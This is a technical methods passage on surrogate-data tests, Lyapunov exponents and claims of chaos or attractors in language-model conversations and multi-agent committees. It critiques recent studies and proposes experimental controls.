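A surrogate-data test compares a measured series with artificial series that share some chosen features with it and are otherwise random. Theiler and colleagues developed the method in the early 1990s to prevent claims of chaos where a simpler model, such as correlated noise, could explain the data. Surrogate-data tests later weakened the case for chaos in EEG recordings. The choice of shared features determines which rival explanation a test can rule out.

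### The procedure

The analyst starts from a null hypothesis, a simple explanation that might account for the data, and generates B surrogate series consistent with it. The analyst then computes one number, the discriminating statistic, for the real series and for each surrogate. Theiler and colleagues used the correlation dimension and the error of a nonlinear forecast, but almost any statistic will do. For a conversation, it could be the average similarity among the last ten replies. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis if the real value is extreme compared with the surrogate values.

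Theiler and colleagues usually measured "extreme" as the number of standard deviations between the real value and the surrogates' mean. That is only reliable if the surrogate values follow a bell curve, and they noted that ranks would be more robust. Schreiber and Schmitz (2000), in *Surrogate time series*, recommend ranks for this reason. If k surrogates have a value at least as extreme as the real one, then

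p = (1 + k)/(B + 1).

If the null hypothesis is true, the real series is drawn in the same way as the B surrogates, so it is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 ranks. With 19 surrogates, the lowest possible p is 1/20 = 0.05, and one surrogate that matches the real value raises it to 0.10. A two-sided test, which counts unusually high or low values, needs 39 surrogates to reach 0.05. More surrogates can make the test more sensitive.

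The analyst has to choose the statistic without looking at how it behaves on the data. Someone who tries 20 independent statistics at the 5 percent level has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of at least one false rejection.

Failing to reject a null hypothesis is weak evidence that it is true. Schreiber and Schmitz tested 1,560 monthly values of the Southern Oscillation Index, a climate record, against 99 surrogates and found no sign of nonlinearity. Because the equations that govern the climate are nonlinear, Schreiber and Schmitz thought the most likely reason was that one monthly series captures too little of the climate's behaviour. A series of 30 reply lengths captures even less of a conversation's behaviour.

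### How to build surrogates

The simplest way to make surrogate data is to shuffle the series. This keeps every value and destroys the order, so rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that the order matters.

Phase randomisation also preserves the linear correlations, or the correlations between values one step apart, two steps apart and so on. Any series of N numbers is a sum of waves that each complete a whole number of cycles over the record. Each wave has a strength and a phase, which is its starting position. The analyst computes the waves with a Fourier transform, keeps their strengths, randomises their phases and adds the waves up again. The linear correlations stay the same because they depend only on the strengths. The phases determine everything else about the series, such as whether the waves line up to form a sudden burst.

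Phase-randomised values roughly follow a bell curve, whatever the original values looked like. Surrogates for reply lengths could even include negative lengths. Theiler and colleagues' amplitude-adjusted method avoids this in three steps:

1. Draw N random numbers from a bell curve and arrange them in the same rank order as the data.
2. Randomise the phases of this new series.
3. Rearrange the original data in the rank order of the result.

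Suppose the data are 3, 9, 4, 20, and the series after step 2 has its second-smallest value first, then its largest, its smallest and its third-smallest. The surrogate is then 4, 20, 3, 9. The null hypothesis is now that the data come from a linear process observed through a fixed distortion that preserves the order of the values. Schreiber and Schmitz illustrate this with a series they made by cubing the values of a simple linear process. The series and its surrogates contain the same kind of dramatic bursts.

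The amplitude-adjusted method preserves the correlations only approximately, because its rescaling steps add a little uncorrelated noise. Schreiber and Schmitz (1996), in *Improved surrogate data for nonlinearity tests*, used it to test 300 strongly correlated series for which the null hypothesis was true. The test rejected the null hypothesis for 66 percent of them, when it should have done so for 5 percent. Their iterated method starts from a shuffled copy of the data and alternates between two corrections. The first replaces the strengths of the copy's waves with those of the data, leaving the phases alone, and the second puts the original values back in the resulting rank order. Each correction partly undoes the other, so the analyst repeats them until the order stops changing. About seven rounds brought the false rejections down to 5 percent.

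Räth and Monetti (2008), in *Surrogates with random Fourier Phases*, used Lorenz's equations to show that amplitude-adjusted and iterated surrogates can both contain correlated phases. Such surrogates have some of the structure the method should remove, which makes real nonlinearity harder to detect.

For a series with several values, or channels, at each step, the analyst draws one random phase shift for each frequency and adds it to every channel. This preserves the correlations between channels, which separate shifts would destroy.

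| Surrogate | What it preserves | What a rejection rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Every value | Independent draws from one distribution |
| Phase-randomised | Mean, variance and linear correlations | A linear process with constant coefficients and bell-curve noise |
| Amplitude-adjusted | Every value, and the linear correlations approximately | The same linear process seen through a fixed, order-preserving distortion |
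| Iterated amplitude-adjusted | Every value, and the linear correlations more closely | The same hypothesis as for amplitude-adjusted surrogates, with fewer false rejections |
| Multichannel, with shared phase shifts | The same features in each channel, and the correlations between channels | Several linear processes linked to one another |

All the methods based on Fourier transforms assume that the process does not change over time. As Schreiber and Schmitz stress, non-stationarity can therefore cause a rejection just as nonlinearity can.

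Fourier-based surrogate methods also assume that the record is one period of an endlessly repeating series, so a gap between the first and last values acts as a sudden jump. Schreiber and Schmitz measure this mismatch by dividing the square of the gap by the sum of squared deviations from the mean. In one of their examples, a ratio of 0.45 percent was enough to make the surrogates visibly rougher than the data. For 30 values of the halving rule, x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + 1, starting at 10, the ratio is 83 percent. A conversation that converges has a similar gap, since it ends far from where it began. The usual remedy is to cut the record so that its ends match, but that would remove the transient.

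Shared phase shifts can also produce surrogate points that match the embedding of no possible text, because each point is a weighted sum of the embeddings of all the real replies. Methods that only reorder whole replies avoid this problem. *Constrained randomization of time series data* (Schreiber, 1998) gives a general method of this kind. The analyst scores each shuffled series by how far it is from having the required features, which can include changes over time, then searches for orderings with low scores.

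### A linear process can have an attractor

Failing to reject linearity is no evidence against a point attractor. The halving rule, for example, has a point attractor at 2 when there is no noise. If Gaussian noise is added, the process, once it has settled, is linear with constant coefficients, exactly as the phase-randomised null hypothesis describes. A correct test at the 5 percent level will therefore fail to reject that hypothesis 95 percent of the time.

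This holds for stationary linear processes in general, because their values always tend back toward the mean. Theiler and colleagues describe the dynamics of their own linear surrogates as contracting. The Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate, so it should be negative for a contracting process (for the halving rule it is ln 0.5, or about −0.69). When Theiler and colleagues applied their estimator of the exponent to the surrogates, it often gave positive values, which would normally indicate chaos, so they realised that the estimator was faulty.

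A nonlinear system near a stable fixed point also tends to look linear. Tan and colleagues state the theorem that, in continuous systems, motion close to a fixed point is equivalent to that of a linear approximation, except in borderline cases where some part of the approximation neither grows nor shrinks. Surrogate-data tests may therefore detect less nonlinearity in a conversation that has settled more tightly.

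Rejecting linearity does not establish an attractor. For example, if a price's large changes come in clusters but a coin toss decides whether each change is up or down, no linear model fits the price, yet it never settles anywhere.

Linearity does matter for three other claims:

- **Chaos.** Under a linear rule, the gap between two runs with the same noise changes in the same way wherever the runs are. If it grows exponentially, it grows forever, and at least one run leaves every bounded region. Chaos requires nearby runs to separate while staying within bounds, so it requires nonlinearity.
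- **Attracting cycles.** The linear rule x(t+1) = 4 − x(t) alternates between 1 and 3 if it starts at 1, and between 0 and 4 if it starts at 0. A push changes the size of the swing for good, so no single cycle attracts the others.
- **Several separate point attractors.** If a linear rule leaves two points unchanged, it also leaves the point halfway between them unchanged, and every other point on the line through them. Two isolated fixed points therefore require nonlinearity.

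Alternation alone doesn't establish an attracting cycle. The rule x(t+1) = 3.8 − 0.9·x(t) + noise alternates above and below 2 for long stretches, although its only attractor without the noise is the fixed point 2. Phase-randomised surrogates of such a series alternate in the same way, so they are a useful comparison for a claimed two-step cycle. Theiler and colleagues warn that the method reproduces very regular oscillations poorly, which could itself cause the test to reject the null hypothesis.

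A test for several attractors needs data from more than one of them, since a run that stays near one may look linear. If a run moves between two regions, the test statistic has to measure how it moves between them. The two clusters of values alone can't justify rejecting the null hypothesis, because amplitude-adjusted surrogates contain the same values.

Testing for a point attractor requires a null hypothesis with no pull toward a centre, such as a random walk. We propose building surrogates by shuffling the steps between successive embeddings and adding them up again from the same starting point. The surrogates have the same steps and endpoints as the real run, but nothing holds them near a centre. If the real run follows the halving rule with noise for 30 steps, then halfway through it will typically lie about 1.2 standard deviations of the settled process from the midpoint between its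 two ends, compared with about 2.7 for the surrogates.

Random wording could produce a false rejection in this test. If a chance phrase puts a reply's embedding unusually far to one side, the next step will tend to go back, even if the conversation's subject is drifting freely. An experimenter can reduce this effect by generating several alternative replies at each turn from the same transcript and averaging their embeddings.

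### Null hypotheses for conversations

Jones and Hauert have already applied one null hypothesis to language models by shuffling chunks of text that agents had written. The designs below are proposals for conversations, though some adapt established methods.

**Shuffled turn order.** The analyst computes an embedding for each reply and shuffles the embeddings within a run. In a dialogue, the analyst shuffles each speaker's replies separately to keep the speakers alternating. The null hypothesis is that the model has a narrow range of replies and draws on it equally at every turn. If the last ten replies are more alike than the last ten in nearly every shuffled order, something changed during the conversation.

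That change could still be a steady trend or ordinary continuity from one reply to the next. A stricter test would use Schreiber's method to search for orderings in which neighbouring replies are as similar on average as in the real conversation. The tendency to stay on a subject for a few turns would then not be enough to reject the null hypothesis.

To test whether each reply is just the model's usual response to the latest message, the experimenter regenerates every reply from only the system prompt and that message. This is a serious alternative explanation for persona drift, because Lu and colleagues found that the latest user message largely predicts how Assistant-like a reply is. If the regenerated replies differ systematically from the real ones, the earlier transcript matters. An attractor is still possible if they don't differ, because the halving rule has one even though it depends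 only on the latest value.

The latest message can contain traces of the earlier conversation, such as mystical vocabulary that built up over 20 turns. A stricter version of the test gives the model only the opening prompt, 30 separate times, to check whether the prompt alone produces the supposed end state immediately. Removing context can also cause new behaviour, such as a request for clarification, so the experimenter should read the regenerated replies before comparing them.

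The analyst can build surrogate conversations by splicing together turns from many runs on the same topic, taking turn 1 from one run, turn 2 from another and so on. Because each reply keeps its turn number, the surrogates preserve any schedule the runs have in common, such as greetings at the start, growing length and thanks at the end, but not the continuity of a single run. Rejecting this null hypothesis rules out the common schedule as a full explanation.

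The splicing test can detect several destinations, but it may not reject the null hypothesis when all runs share a single attractor. Suppose 20 of 40 runs end on poetry and 20 on computer code. Turns 29 and 30 share a theme in every real run, but in only about half of the spliced runs. If all 40 runs end on poetry, the two turns share a theme both before and after splicing.

**A fitted mean-reverting model.** Theiler and colleagues used the process

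x(t) = a₀ + a₁·x(t−1) + σ·e(t),

where e(t) is bell-curve noise with variance 1. They set a₁ to the correlation between neighbouring values, a₀ to the mean times (1 − a₁), and σ² to the variance times (1 − a₁²). Suppose replies average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, and the correlation between one length and the next is 0.6. Then a₁ = 0.6, a₀ = 80 and σ = 40. The surrogates are new runs of this process.

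The null hypothesis here is that one steady pull plus noise produces the long stays or apparent phases in a run. Marwan's simulated process, whose recurrence statistics seemed to change from quarter to quarter, shows why this explanation needs testing. Rejecting it could point to switching between regions, a cycle or a change over time. Failing to reject it is consistent with a single point attractor, so a researcher who claims one shouldn't use this as the hypothesis to reject.

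The fit is imprecise for short conversations. With 30 turns and an estimated correlation of 0.6, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. Schreiber and Schmitz add that fitting a model to the data makes the data very typical of that model, which biases the test against rejecting the null hypothesis. Pooling many runs that follow the same rule reduces both problems.

### False positives when both series drift

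Shuffling can fail badly when a series changes over time. In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) measured this failure with software agents that learn two games by trial and error. The agents start by acting at random and explore less and less over the first 7,823 of 12,000 rounds. Papadopoulos and Psannis tested for influence using transfer entropy, which measures how much one agent's last action helps predict another's next action, beyond what the second agent's own last action predicts.

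The two agents in each of the 2,000 test pairs per game came from separate runs, so neither could have influenced the other. A test with 200 shuffled surrogates at the 5 percent level still gave a positive result for influence in 100 percent of pairs in one game and 99.95 percent in the other.

Suppose two coins each land heads with probability 0.9 in the first half of a long record and 0.1 in the second half. If the first coin lands heads, the toss probably came from the first half, so the second coin is likely to land heads too. The probability that it does is (0.9² + 0.1²)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.82. After the analyst shuffles one of the records, this probability falls to 0.5. The coins are independent within each half, but the real pair looks connected because shuffling has removed the drift from one record.

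Shifting a whole series in time instead of shuffling it did not help, with error rates of 100 and 98.2 percent. Giving agents different exploration schedules did not help either. The most reliable remedy was to divide the record into 32 blocks of training time and shuffle only within each block. This preserves the drift from block to block and brought the false positives down to 5.25 and 5.50 percent. In the coin example, shuffling within each half leaves the probability at 0.82, so the real pair no longer stands out.

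Discarding the early rounds worked in one game, with 3.05 percent false positives, but left 11.8 percent in the other. Shuffling within blocks had an error rate of 9.8 percent when the first game had four learning agents instead of one. It can also miss slow influence, because the surrogates preserve slow changes. When agents influenced others through a gradual change in behaviour, it detected 43 percent of the links, while discarding the early rounds detected 57.5 percent.

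A surrogate-data test could falsely report influence between two copies of a model in conversation. Suppose both write longer and warmer replies as the conversation goes on, but neither responds to the other's warmth. Shuffling one speaker's turns removes that speaker's drift, so the original conversation will look more connected than the shuffled versions. Shuffling only within blocks of five turns would preserve most of the drift if it is slow. An experimenter can also check a test by pairing one speaker with a partner from a different conversation. A test at the 5 percent level should report influence in about 5 percent of these mismatched pairs.

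### Where in the analysis to randomise

Most analyses of conversations embed the text, cluster the embeddings and compute a statistic from the clusters. The analyst can randomise at any of these stages, and the choice of stage can reverse the conclusion. Herrera-Marín (2026), in *Where should the null live?*, showed this with daily air-pollution readings from 31 stations in Chile. The study counted the days each week when fine-particle pollution exceeded the national standard, removed the trend and the seasonal cycle, and tested whether the worst weeks clustered together.

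Tests using iterated surrogates of the weekly series rejected the null hypothesis at all 31 stations. When Herrera-Marín instead randomised the daily readings and repeated the counting, only 2 stations showed significant clustering. Tests using a model with seasonal pollution levels and short day-to-day memory found significant clustering at 3 stations, and their results matched those from the daily surrogates at 30 of the 31 stations.

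The weekly surrogates failed mainly because days above the standard were concentrated in winter. The surrogates reproduced the values and linear correlations of the weekly series but scattered the worst weeks across the year. When Herrera-Marín set a different threshold for each month, so that every month had about the same share of high days, rejections based on the weekly series fell from 31 to 6.

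Herrera-Marín then rearranged the daily readings without changing any weekly count. Randomising the rearranged readings gave a median p of 0.036, compared with 0.45 for the original readings. The daily test therefore depends on information missing from the weekly counts, so no method using only the counts can reproduce it. Herrera-Marín cautions that the daily surrogates are so tightly constrained that tests using them may miss some real structure.

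Kaplanski's overlapping text windows would raise the same difficulty. If an analyst shuffles the window embeddings, the overlap will make the real run look far more continuous than the surrogates, even if all its replies are unrelated. Shuffling the replies before rebuilding the windows gives the surrogates the same overlap. Testing a claim about what a model writes requires randomising the replies and then repeating every later step, including centring and clustering.

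### Books compared with two kinds of control

Degli Esposti and Montemurro compared their 28 books with both the shuffled copies and a memory-matched control. They measured burstiness using the moments when a text enters the top 5 percent of values along one direction in embedding space. In *War and Peace*, for example, one direction picks out military vocabulary. Burstiness is the standard deviation of the gaps between these moments, divided by the mean gap. If the moments came independently, burstiness would be √0.95, or about 0.975.

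To build the memory-matched control, Degli Esposti and Montemurro replaced each word in a book with its frequency rank, measured how strongly the ranks stayed correlated over long distances, and generated a random ordering of the same words with matching correlations. The books were on average 26 percent burstier than either control, and they were burstier than both in all 560 combinations of book and direction. The two controls were almost indistinguishable.

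The memory-matched control rules out patterns of common and rare words as the cause of the bursts. It is a weaker test of ordinary continuity of subject, because words of similar frequency can have unrelated meanings. The correlation between neighbouring words along these directions averaged 0.099 in the books but 0.001 in the memory-matched texts. Short-range continuity therefore remains a possible explanation, as it does for Jones and Hauert's shuffled chunks. Testing it would require surrogates that match the correlations in embedding space.

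## Claims of chaos in language models

Researchers who call language models chaotic mainly point out that a slight change to the input can lead to a different text. Chaos in the mathematical sense also requires that the system be deterministic, that its trajectories stay within bounds without settling into a cycle, and that small differences between them grow exponentially on average. The largest Lyapunov exponent measures the rate of this growth.

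### Estimating a Lyapunov exponent

Suppose two runs start a tiny distance d(0) apart, and d(t) is the distance between them after t steps. If the gap grows exponentially,

d(t) ≈ d(0)·e^(λt), so ln d(t) ≈ ln d(0) + λt.

The slope of ln d(t) against time is λ. Strictly, the largest Lyapunov exponent is the long-run value of this slope for a vanishingly small starting gap. For the chaotic rule x(t+1) = 4·x(t)·(1 − x(t)), this exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69, so a small gap doubles at each step on average.

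The gap cannot keep doubling, because both runs stay between 0 and 1. A gap of one millionth reaches full size after about 20 steps and then only fluctuates. A line through the first 20 steps has a slope of 0.69, but a line from the start to step 60 has a slope of about 0.23. The analyst therefore has to fit the slope while the gap is still small. Another method shrinks the gap back to its starting size after every step and averages the logarithms of the growth factors, so the measurement can continue for the whole run.

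A positive exponent alone does not establish chaos, since gaps also double under the unbounded rule x(t+1) = 2·x(t) − 2.

Noise can also make an exponent look positive. Jones (2026) gives a rough formula for this in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*. If both runs carry noise of relative size σ and the analyst resets the gap between them to ε after each step, the estimated exponent is about ln(√2·σ/ε) whenever that exceeds the true exponent. With σ = 0.00001 and ε = 0.000001, the false exponent is 2.65. Making ε ten times smaller raises it to 4.95 but would not change a real exponent. Token sampling adds much larger noise of the same kind.

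Greedy decoding removes the sampling noise, but text is still discrete. Two different texts can't be arbitrarily close together, so the Lyapunov exponent, which is defined in the limit as the gap between starting points shrinks to zero, has no direct meaning for text. A greedy run with a full context window also has finitely many possible states, so it must end in a cycle. Computer simulations of Lorenz's equations have finitely many states too, but they approximate a continuous rule that does have a Lyapunov exponent. A claim of chaos in text needs to identify a continuous rule that the text generation approximates in the same way.

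### A continuous loop with measurable chaos

Jones made the rule continuous by averaging over tokens instead of choosing one. A language model represents each input token as a list of numbers. At every step, the loop averaged these lists over the whole vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability, and fed the average back in. The model's input was the fixed prompt followed by only the latest average. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the state was therefore a single list of 896 numbers, and the rule was smooth and deterministic.

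Jones varied the temperature and the strength of a vector added inside the network. He counted a setting as chaotic if its exponent exceeded 0.001 and the run did not repeat with a period of 32 steps or fewer. About 30 percent of the settings in the main map were chaotic by this criterion. In a sample of settings, exponents computed from the network's exact derivatives agreed with the measured ones to within 0.0041. Jones then extended 192 of the runs labelled chaotic to 100,000 steps. Of these, 49 were long transients that ended in repeating loops, and the other 143 showed no cycle by the end.

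As Jones changed the settings, a cycle repeatedly doubled in length before the system became chaotic. The spacing between doublings shrank each time by a factor approaching 4.669, Feigenbaum's constant, which appears in many simple systems that become chaotic.

This is strong evidence of chaos, but in a different system from a chat. Jones does not claim that ordinary sampled generation is chaotic, and notes that as the temperature approaches 0, the loop becomes greedy decoding, which inevitably repeats.

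### Small changes to a reasoning model's prompt

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, looked for chaos in models that do choose tokens. They used greedy decoding with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They added a random vector of length 0.00035 or 0.0004 to the numbers representing the prompt, then compared the resulting runs, mainly by the distance between their hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally for each token.

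In about 90 percent of pairs, both runs began with identical text. The distance between their hidden states stayed small and sometimes shrank, which gives a negative exponent. Then one token differed, and the distance jumped. Jaca and colleagues acknowledge that exponential curves fit this pattern poorly and that they could not estimate the exponent robustly. They regard the jumps as consistent with chaos in a system with discrete states, and instead count the tokens before the first difference. Separation looked smoother when they compared embeddings of whole sentences, but they attribute this to averaging over many tokens.

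Another of their experiments, which limited how many earlier tokens the model could attend to, counts against exponential growth. With a window of intermediate size, some pairs never diverged, because identical generated tokens filled the window and pushed out the altered prompt. A small difference typically grows in a chaotic system, but here it disappeared from the text when the model chose the same token in both runs. With a long window, the altered prompt stays in the input and the difference persists, so the experiment is closer to running two slightly different rules than to following two nearby points under one rule.

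The jumps are well supported. Jaca and colleagues saw divergence with several distance measures, and changing the sentence encoder or the length of the averaging window made little difference. Their other evidence for chaos, from recurrence plots and correlation dimensions, is weaker. The researchers compared hidden states from the last layer with those from the first layer and with random vectors. The last layer produced more short diagonal lines in the recurrence plots, and its correlation sum scaled in a way they consider consistent with low-dimensional chaos. The first layer resembled random vectors.

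Random vectors have no continuity from one to the next, so comparing against them has the same weakness as comparing against a shuffled series. Correlated noise would differ from random vectors too, and it can also produce short diagonal lines. Jaca and colleagues did not run a surrogate-data test that preserved the correlations. Their correlation sum includes pairs of neighbouring tokens, which can lower the estimated dimension when hidden states change gradually.

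With a context of 3,096 tokens, a dimension estimated from the slope over a tenfold range of distances cannot exceed about 7, whatever process generated the points. The paper stresses that its estimate is orders of magnitude below the 1,536 dimensions of the hidden states, but any process would produce a gap that large under these conditions.

The most informative control that Jaca and colleagues ran was sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which disrupted the scaling in the last layer but left the first layer largely unaffected. They conclude that randomness suppresses the chaos. Sampling could instead have disrupted the scaling by making the text less repetitive. Greedy decoding makes small models more likely to repeat themselves, and Jaca and colleagues traced stripes in some of their recurrence plots to lists and repeated templates.

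### Growth from layer to layer

*Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Leng et al., 2025) concludes that language models are chaotic systems, based on a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" that describes change across a model's layers. In a related measurement on a 40-layer model, the magnitude of a token's representation grew by a factor of about 1.32 per layer in the first ten layers and 1.08 in later ones.

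As with Chytas and Singh's concept attractors, the steps go from layer to layer within one calculation, so there is no long run to average over. One representation can also grow without two representations moving apart. A quasi-Lyapunov exponent therefore cannot show whether two conversations move apart over their turns.

### Committees that reach different decisions

In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) studied separation over repeated rounds. Committees of five AI agents discussed 12 policy scenarios for 20 rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote an argument and divided its preference among three options. The committee voted at the end.

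The clearest evidence comes from committees that Shimao and colleagues ran on their own hardware with greedy decoding. Repeating a run exactly gave an identical transcript. They prepared 20 versions of each scenario: the original, ten rephrasings written by an AI, and nine with only formatting changes. They checked by hand that the versions kept the same facts and options. The committees' preferences still moved apart in nearly all scenarios, and the final decision often changed. Since exact reruns were identical, the changes in wording and formatting must have caused the differences.

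Discussion seems to amplify the effects of wording. Agents that judged the case once, without discussion, were often less sensitive to wording, though not in every scenario. In separate tests on commercial models, Shimao and colleagues reduced the number of earlier arguments the agents could read from 15 to 3. The runs then moved apart more slowly in all four scenarios tested.

To measure separation, they averaged the five agents' preferences at each round t and computed the mean distance D(t) between runs. They then fitted a line to ln D(t) over rounds 3 to 20 and called its slope an empirical Lyapunov exponent. The slopes below come from a health financing scenario in which commercial models received the same prompt repeatedly at temperature 0, so they describe variation between reruns, not the effect of rewording. Over the 17 steps from round 3 to round 20, a slope λ implies that D(t)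 grows by a factor of e^(17λ).

| Committee | Slope per round | Implied growth, rounds 3 to 20 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no assigned roles | 0.0221 | 1.5 times | 31 rounds |
| Several models, assigned roles | 0.0519 | 2.4 times | 13 rounds |
| One model, assigned roles | 0.0541 | 2.5 times | 13 rounds |
| Several models, no assigned roles | 0.0947 | 5.0 times | 7 rounds |

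At the lowest slope, the distance would take longer than the whole discussion to double. Its size is also limited, because each set of preferences adds up to 1 and two committees can therefore be at most √2, or about 1.41, apart. The average over 20 runs cannot exceed 0.99, which it reaches only if seven committees give all their support to one option, seven to another and six to the third. A fivefold rise is therefore possible only if D was below about 0.2 at round 3.

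These slopes do not establish exponential growth, because linear growth can produce similar values. A straight-line rise in D(t) from 1 to 5 has a fitted slope of 0.088, close to the highest value in the table. A plot of D(t) might distinguish the two at fivefold growth, because halfway through, the line is 34 percent higher than an exponential curve with the same endpoints. When D(t) grows by a factor of only 1.5, the difference at the halfway point is about 2 percent.

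Slower growth can also give slopes like these. If the runs separated like independent random walks, D would grow as √t, and the fit over rounds 3 to 20 would give a slope of 0.051, almost exactly the values in the two middle rows. If D grew in proportion to t, it would give 0.102, which is higher than any value in the table.

Shimao and colleagues tested one slope against chance by shuffling the order of the rounds within each run 2,000 times. The observed slope was far larger than the slopes from the shuffled data (p < 0.001). This is good evidence that the distance increased over time, but a linear increase would also pass this test.

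The slope also does not behave like a Lyapunov exponent when the source of the differences changes. In an immigration scenario with assigned roles, it was 0.084 for repeated runs of one prompt and 0.030 for six different wordings. Shimao and colleagues suggest that the rewordings were smaller disturbances than the numerical noise on the provider's servers, but a Lyapunov exponent does not depend on the size of a small disturbance. The slope was also about the same at temperature 0.7 (0.082) as at temperature 0, so it does not distinguish deterministic separation from the spread caused by random sampling.

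Shimao and colleagues describe their slopes as "operational instability indices rather than formal proofs of deterministic chaos". Their supplementary material uses the term more loosely, with a table headed "Chaos landscape" and a reference to "chaotic amplification". The reruns were identical and the rewordings diverged, which supports the more cautious description.

### Near-ties between tokens

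Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, examined how a small disturbance changes a committee's transcript. The margin at a position is the highest-scoring token's lead over the runner-up. They replayed a committee discussion exactly, chose positions with small or large margins, and altered the model's hidden state once at each one. They counted a trial as a branch if any of the next ten tokens changed.

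The text branched in 604 of 5,120 trials at low-margin tokens (11.8 percent) and in none of 2,560 trials at high-margin tokens. Some of the disturbances were very large, but the difference remained without the two largest sizes, with branches in 142 of 3,840 low-margin trials and none of 1,920 high-margin trials. Disturbances designed to narrow the margin caused a branch in 43.3 percent of trials, compared with 2.5 percent for those designed to widen it.

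All the main trials came from five agent turns in one scenario, so the 11.8 percent figure does not estimate how often committees branch in practice. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai repeated the comparison in five more scenarios and found branches in 542 of 3,640 low-margin trials and 3 of 1,820 high-margin trials.

They also continued 15 of the low-margin branches to the end of the discussion. The text stayed different in all 15, but preferences or the decision changed in only four, including three that ended with a different decision. A changed token can therefore alter the outcome, though the other agents often reach the same outcome anyway. The study had no matched single-agent runs, so it cannot show that committees amplify a branch more than a single model would. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai do not claim chaos in the long-run sense.

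Rounding alone can decide which token a model picks when two are nearly tied. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models and prompts in two 16-bit number formats. Between 49 and 100 percent of prompts produced different outputs, depending on the model and benchmark, and a single changed token often led to a different continuation. When they recomputed the final scores more precisely, but only for near-ties, the share of identical outputs rose by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of processor.

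### Why a jump is not exponential separation

Suppose the top two tokens score 5.00 and 4.99. A disturbance that shifts the difference by less than 0.01 leaves the chosen token unchanged, but a slightly larger shift towards the runner-up changes it, and the rest of the text may then differ completely. The disturbance's effect on that token therefore does not grow gradually.

Exponential separation has no such threshold. If λ is 0.1 per token, making a disturbance 1,000 times smaller delays a given amount of separation by ln(1000)/0.1, or about 69 tokens. With near-ties, the delay can be much longer. Suppose the disturbance's effect on the scores stays constant, and small margins of all sizes are about equally common. A disturbance 1,000 times smaller then flips one-thousandth as many tokens, so a typical wait of 100 tokens for a flip becomes 100,000.

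The number of tokens before the first difference, which Jaca and colleagues use in place of an exponent, is therefore ambiguous when they measure it at only one size of disturbance. Measuring it over a wide range of sizes would help separate the two explanations, though rounding error limits how small the disturbances can be. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) moved a model's input in steps of 10^−10 near a tie between tokens, and the winning token differed in 15 to 16 percent of pairs of neighbouring points. They call this behaviour chaotic, but it comes from rounding errors within one calculation, not from two texts separating over time.

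### What "chaotic" would add to "sensitive"

If a committee is sensitive to small changes, one transcript may not represent what it would decide. Anyone relying on such a system should run it with several harmless rewordings, whether or not the system is chaotic.

Calling the system chaotic would add the claim that small differences between runs keep growing exponentially, on average, and that the runs never settle. It would also suggest that nearby runs usually stay on the same attractor and have similar long-run statistics, even though they differ at any given turn.

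A system can be sensitive to its starting point without being chaotic. The rule x(t+1) = 1.5·x(t) − 0.5·x(t)³ has attractors at −1 and 1, and their basins meet at 0. If two runs start at −0.001 and 0.001, the gap between them grows by a factor of nearly 1.5 per step at first, from 0.002 to about 0.57 in 14 steps. An analyst who fitted a slope to those steps would get a positive exponent of about 0.4. By step 20, however, one run has settled at −1 and the other at 1.

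The committees may be doing something similar. When Shimao and colleagues gave one committee six wordings of the immigration scenario, four runs converged on one option and two on another. Six runs are too few to establish two attractors, but the split looks more like runs starting on either side of a boundary between basins than like runs wandering on a single chaotic attractor.

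## Testing for return: many starting points and deliberate disturbances

The committee whose six runs split four to two may have two attractors, but watching those runs for longer would not show whether either group returns after a disturbance. To test this, an experimenter can save a transcript at turn 20, continue it many times, and insert an extra paragraph into half of the copies. Because all the copies continue from the same state, any systematic difference between the halves comes from that paragraph.

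A large enough disturbance may take far too long to occur by chance. Suppose the halving rule has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A settled run then varies around 2 with a standard deviation of about 0.12, so 3 is nearly nine standard deviations away. Watching the run would almost certainly not show what happens at 3, but an experimenter can start a run there.

### Designing the experiment

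The starting points have to differ in the quantity the experimenter measures. Ko and Geiping varied the topic of their debates, but they subtracted each topic's average embedding before comparing runs, which removes most of the difference between topics. They also replaced the supporter and opponent with two neutral discussants, and the models still separated, so the assigned roles do not explain the result. A harder test would be to give one model a transcript from late in another model's debate and see whether the conversation moves to the first model's usual region.

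Some starting points may not lead to the supposed attractor. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), 35 of 50 opening sentences led two models to repeat each other within 25 turns. The other 15 may lie outside the basin or may need more turns. The 35 do not show that there is only one attractor, because conversations that repeat different sentences have ended in different places.

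For each disturbed run, the experimenter needs at least two undisturbed runs from the same state. One is compared with the disturbed run, and the disagreement between the two undisturbed runs gives the stochastic floor, which is how often runs of the same setup end differently because of random sampling alone. With small samples, the effect of a disturbance is hard to distinguish from this floor. If the floor is 35 percent and the disturbance does nothing, the rates measured in two groups of 50 runs can still differ by up to about 19 percentage points by chance, at the usual 95 percent level.

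The disturbance should come after the runs have settled, because an earlier one may only send them through a different transient. Small disturbances test stability, and a series of larger ones shows roughly how far the basin extends.

A long follow-up is necessary, but a shrinking effect is not always a return. If we push one of two random walks by 8, and each walk has independent steps of standard deviation 1, the push hardly stands out after 32 steps because two undisturbed walks are typically 8 apart by then. Yet neither walk has returned. Averaging over many runs distinguishes this case from a real return. The average of the pushed walks stays 8 away from the average of the others, whereas under the halving rule with noise the gap between the averages falls to 4, 2, 1 and so on.

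The experimenter should fix in advance the clusters, the final turn, and the distance that counts as a return. Otherwise, a run that wanders between regions will satisfy some definition of return chosen afterward.

### Estimating an attractor's position and strength

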